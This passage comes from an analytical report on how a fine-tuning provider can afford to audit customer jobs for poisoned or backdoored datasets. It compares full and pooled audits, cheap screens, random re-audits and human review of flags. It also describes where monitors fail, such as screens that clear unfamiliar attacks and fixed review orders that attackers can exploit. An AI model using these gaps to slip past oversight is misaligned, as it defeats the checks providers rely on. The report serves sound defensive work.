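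With these numbers, the provider can afford to audit every job automatically, so it needs random selection mainly for human reviews, re-audits of released models and choosing extra checks.

### What each level of auditing costs

The table compares three policies and a cheaper variant in which the agent reads data, queries the model and runs the adapted benchmark. The variant's $5 price is also an assumption.

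| Policy | Audits | Human review | Total | Share of fees | Harmful jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of every job | $50,000 | $25,500 | $75,500 | 6.3% | 28 | 100 |
| Full audit of a random quarter | $12,500 | $6,400 | $18,900 | 1.6% | 7 | 25 |
| Pooled audit of every job | $100,000 | $4,900 | $104,900 | 8.7% | 25 | 0 |
| Adapted benchmark on every job | $50,000 | $4,500 | $54,500 | 4.5% | 23 | 0 |

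The zeros hold only if the rates measured on five harmless datasets also hold for real customers.

Full audits cost about $2,700 per attack caught, whether the provider audits every job or a random quarter of them. If audits only blocked attacks and never deterred them, auditing a random quarter would therefore never be the best choice. Auditing every job would be better if a missed attack did more than about $2,700 of damage, and auditing none would be better if it did less.

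Auditing a random quarter of jobs can still make sense as a deterrent. It keeps away attackers who would lose at least 6.1 times what they hope to gain if they were caught. If all attackers had that much to lose, the provider would spend about $17,500 a month on audits and false alarms and suffer almost no attacks. But 86% of attacks by anyone with less to lose would get through. Full audits of every job deter anyone who would lose at least 0.78 times the hoped-for gain.

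*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) offers some support for light random checks. In its simulation, one AI agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them, sometimes after checking a few of the first agent's claims at random. Bad approvals stayed rare even when the second agent could check very little. But they were rare at every level of auditing, perhaps less because of the audits than because the second agent also turned down doubtful proposals that came without checkable claims.

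Pooled audits look expensive next to the adapted benchmark. They catch about two more harmful jobs a month for an extra $50,000, or roughly $25,000 each. That could be worthwhile for a provider's strongest model, but probably not for the rest. Full audits catch about five more than the adapted benchmark, at about $3,900 per extra catch, but they also flag 100 honest customers.

### Why a cheap screen shouldn't clear jobs

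The provider could try to save most of the $50,000 by auditing only the jobs that a cheap check flags as suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 system for recognizing objects in pictures. Its first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

AI companies now use two-stage checks on conversations with their models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, and it uses about a fortieth as much computing power as an earlier design that ran one strong classifier on everything. Testers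 spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

The first stage can be oversensitive because, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI has used a similar design against biological misuse, with a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. For misalignment, OpenAI chose full coverage and monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for signs of it, even though this takes significant computing power.

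A fine-tuning provider has much less to gain from a first stage, because it handles thousands of jobs and not billions of messages. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives a simple rule for when a first stage saves money:

cost of the screen < (1 − share of jobs it passes on) × cost of the full check

A screen that sends 20% of jobs to a $5 full audit saves money if it costs less than $4 per job. Almost any automatic check costs less than that, but this comparison leaves out the attacks that the screen wrongly clears. If the screen were free, it would save the provider about $56,000 a month, including the savings from fewer false alarms. If each missed attack does $10,000 of damage, those savings disappear once the screen clears about 20% of the attacks that a full audit would have caught.

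Screens can easily do worse than that on unfamiliar attacks. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested first-stage filters for a model that looks for attacks on websites. On its own, the model escalated 99% of one family of attacks that the researchers kept out of training. When a simple text classifier passed it only the most suspicious 20% of traffic, the share fell to 19%. A better classifier kept it at 79%. A set of rules that used no attack examples was the best filter for this family, at 97%, but it passed only 29% of login-bypass attacks to the model because most of them resembled normal traffic.

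*WebOverlay* (2026) reports a similar failure in software that finds pop-ups covering web pages. Sending half as many pages to the stronger model made the software miss about a third of the pop-ups, so the paper recommends running that model on every page when misses matter.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It uses a lightweight gate to determine when a language model should audit an AI agent's actions. Tuning the gate and the audit instructions together cut the number of audits by 62% and raised detection from 47.5% to 95% on the tasks used for tuning. On entirely new tasks, detection was still good at 72.8%, with a 5.9% false positive rate, but a provider that relied on the 95% figure would badly overestimate how much it would detect on such tasks.

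These results come from other fields, and a screen for fine-tuning jobs might do better. But an audit costs $5, so the provider has little reason to risk skipping the jobs that look clean. It should still audit those jobs, and use the screen to reject openly harmful files and pick jobs for extra checks.

### The policy step by step

Assume that 1,000 of the monthly jobs use the provider's strongest model, and that customers keep each tuned model in service for six months, so about 60,000 models are in service at any time. The provider then takes these steps:

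1. Screen every dataset on upload.
2. Give every remaining job a full audit, and add a pooled audit for jobs on the strongest model.
3. After the customer has submitted the job, draw one extra check at random from several that use different kinds of evidence.
4. Send 25 randomly chosen jobs that raised no flag to human reviewers.
5. Have a person review every flag before acting against a customer.
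6. Re-audit 3,000 released models, half of them from the 6,000 built on the strongest model.
7. Run 40 new harmful test jobs, then update the table of detection rates and the probabilities of the extra checks.

| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 full audits | $50,000 |
| 1,000 pooled audits | $10,000 |
| 10,000 extra checks at an assumed $1 each | $10,000 |
| 3,000 re-audits | $15,000 |
| 40 test jobs and their audits | $5,000 |
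| About 200 human reviews | $40,000 |
| Total | $130,000 |

The total is about 11% of fees. It leaves out the data screen, which the provider runs anyway, and the cost of developing new checks.

Every job gets a full audit, so the provider uses the class only to decide how much more to do. If 20 of the 50 harmful jobs target the strongest model, full audits catch about 11 of them. Pooled audits catch about four more if the two kinds of audit miss attacks independently, and none if they miss the same ones. Both use the same kind of agent, so the true number is probably closer to zero than to four. The provider can measure it on its test jobs.

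The extra checks in step 3 should therefore rely on different evidence, such as changes in the weights. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less alike than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

One suitable check is the search for poisoned tasks in *Localize-and-Detect*. If the provider has stored the base model's answers, the search takes about 0.21 hours on an H100, a common data-center processor, and costs about $0.63 at an assumed $3 an hour. On the paper's original hardware, an audit took 0.55 hours with stored answers and 2.7 hours without them. A provider with only a few base models can reuse the stored answers for thousands of jobs.

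#### Why re-audits have to be selective

Re-auditing all 60,000 models every month would cost $300,000, plus $120,000 to review about 600 false alarms. The total of $420,000 is more than a third of the provider's income. The provider can afford to audit each job once because only 10,000 new jobs arrive each month, but released models accumulate, and each would need another audit every month.

Under the policy above, a model built on the strongest base has a 25% chance of being re-audited each month, and other models have a chance of just under 3%. If each re-audit has an independent 56.2% chance of finding the harm, a harmful model on the strongest base has about a 60% chance of being detected within six months.

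*ReplayAudit* (2026) shows that concentrating on the cases that seem risky can make an audit slower. In its method, a customer repeats a sample of the training steps to check that a contractor fine-tuned a model as agreed. When about half of the altered steps were in the group that looked risky, focusing on that group cut audit time by 49% to 67%, compared with a plain random sample that had about the same chance of finding an altered step. When none of the altered steps were in that group, the audit took 38% longer. The provider's random re-audits of ordinary models guard against a similar mistake.

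#### What reviews and tests can measure

The 25 random reviews in step 4 serve the same purpose as random audits, because reviews of flagged jobs alone can't show how many attacks the audits missed. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that statisticians have studied this bias in selective checking since at least 1983.

Random reviews find harmful jobs slowly for this provider. About 22 harmful jobs escape the full audits and are spread among nearly 9,900 unflagged jobs, so 25 random reviews have only about a 5% chance of including one. The provider can improve the odds by picking jobs with fairly high risk scores more often and weighting the results to correct for the uneven selection.

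Test jobs measure misses faster, because the provider knows that all of them are harmful. Forty tests estimate the detection rate to within about 15 percentage points. That is enough to notice a large drop in detection but not a small one, so the provider should also combine results over several months. It should write new tests each month, because checks tuned on old tests can look better than they are.

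### Deciding which flags people review

The $200 cost of a human review is one of the least certain assumptions. The closest published figures come from *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with AI models at sorting videos for advertisers. Professional reviewers cost $974 for 1,500 videos, or about 65 cents each, while the AI models cost $25 to $459 in total. The people were more accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.98, versus 0.86 to 0.91 for the models.

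Those reviewers watched at most a minute of each video and looked for content such as alcohol or violence. Deciding whether a dataset contains a backdoor takes much longer and requires an expensive specialist. The earlier assumption of two hours at $100 an hour seems reasonable, but the real cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Even with these short videos, they missed about 3% of the risky ones. If specialists wrongly cleared 20% of the harmful jobs that full audits flag, the policy would stop about 22 harmful jobs instead of 28.

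At two hours each, 200 reviews take 400 hours a month, roughly the work of three people. Specialists may be hard to hire, so the provider also needs a plan for months when it has more flags than reviewers can handle. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) warns that any fixed order, including the obvious one of highest risk score first, lets determined attackers choose attacks that people rarely investigate.

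Security teams have long had more alerts than they can investigate. Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, in *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, describe a US Air Force unit whose systems produced millions of alerts a day. Automatic filtering still left thousands, far too many for its analysts. In the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, the company's systems raised alarms, but people missed them among all the others. Schlenker and colleagues recommend assigning alerts to analysts at random, with probabilities that reflect the possible damage and each analyst's skills. Finding the best probabilities is very hard in general, but becomes manageable if each analyst spends the same time on every kind of alert.

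Tong and colleagues developed a method for defending against attackers who know the defender's policy and can see which alerts people have already investigated. The method is similar to the one Lin and colleagues used for placing sensors. In tests on fraud and network intrusion, the random policy it produced did better than the alternatives in nearly all cases, including cases where the defender had misjudged the attacker's resources.

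Risk scores would not help the fine-tuning provider much anyway, because most flagged jobs would get the same score. At the auditing study's rates, only about 3 of the provider's 128 flagged jobs would score 10. The other 125 would score 9, and only about 25 of those would be harmful. The provider should therefore pick which of the 125 to inspect at random, giving more weight to jobs on its strongest model.

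It could also run a pooled audit on each flagged job, for about $1,300 in total, and review the jobs with the highest pooled scores more often. But it shouldn't use those scores to close cases, because the pooled audits could miss many of the 28 harmful jobs. They would confirm about 25 if they caught almost the same attacks as the full audits, but only 14 if the two audits' results were independent.

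While a flagged model awaits human review, the provider must either hold it back or release it. Holding it back is safer but makes honest customers wait. The provider could let them choose between waiting and retraining on a weaker model, and should tell them how long a review normally takes.

### Which assumptions change the choice

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the option with the lowest total cost if each missed attack does $10,000 of damage and audits deter nobody. The options are no audits and the four policies compared earlier.

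| Change | Cost of full audits on every job | Harmful jobs caught | Cheapest option overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $75,500 | 28 | Full audits |
| 5 harmful jobs in 10,000 | $70,600 | 3 | No audits |
| 500 harmful jobs in 10,000 | $125,200 | 281 | Full audits |
| Every kind of audit detects only 10% | $70,900 | 5 | No audits |
| Full audits detect 90% | $78,900 | 45 | Full audits |
| Full audits have a 0.1% false positive rate | $57,600 | 28 | Full audits |
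| Full audits have a 5% false positive rate | $155,100 | 28 | Adapted benchmark |
| Reviews cost $50 | $56,400 | 28 | Full audits |
| Reviews cost $1,000 | $177,600 | 28 | Adapted benchmark |

Whether audits are worth their cost depends on the harmful share and the detection rate. With the other figures unchanged, full audits pay for themselves if at least 13 jobs in 10,000 are harmful, or if they detect at least 14% of attacks. As before, the provider should use its worst measured detection rate, not the average, and remember that the audits may be keeping the harmful share low.

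The choice of audit depends on the false positive rates and the cost of a review. The adapted benchmark becomes the better choice if the false positive rate of full audits is more than about 2.7 percentage points higher than the benchmark's, or if a review costs more than about $520. The study's data can't rule out a difference in false positive rates that large.

Harm to honest customers could also change the choice. The calculation so far counts only the provider's own review costs, but a false alarm may delay a customer's product or lose it a contract. If the average harm is more than about $340 per false alarm, the adapted benchmark is better. Many businesses would probably lose more than that from a delay of a week or two, so the provider should test both kinds of audit on several hundred past jobs before choosing.

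The best choice of audit also depends on how much damage a missed attack does. Below about $2,400, no audit pays for itself by blocking attacks alone. The adapted benchmark is best between $2,400 and $3,900, and full audits are best above that. These thresholds can differ by class, so a provider might sensibly use the adapted benchmark for its small models and full audits for the others.

The price of an audit matters less. If each missed attack does $10,000 of damage, full audits would remain worthwhile at up to about $25 each, five times the assumed price.

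Whether a provider can afford such audits also depends on what it charges. Full audits and the reviews they lead to cost about $7.55 per job, which is less than 10% of the fee only if the average fee is more than about $75. The $120 average comes from OpenAI's service, which is closing to new jobs. On a service where customers train small adapters for $5 each, full audits would cost more than customers pay. Such a provider could still audit every job on its strongest model, but would have to audit only a random sample of the cheap jobs.
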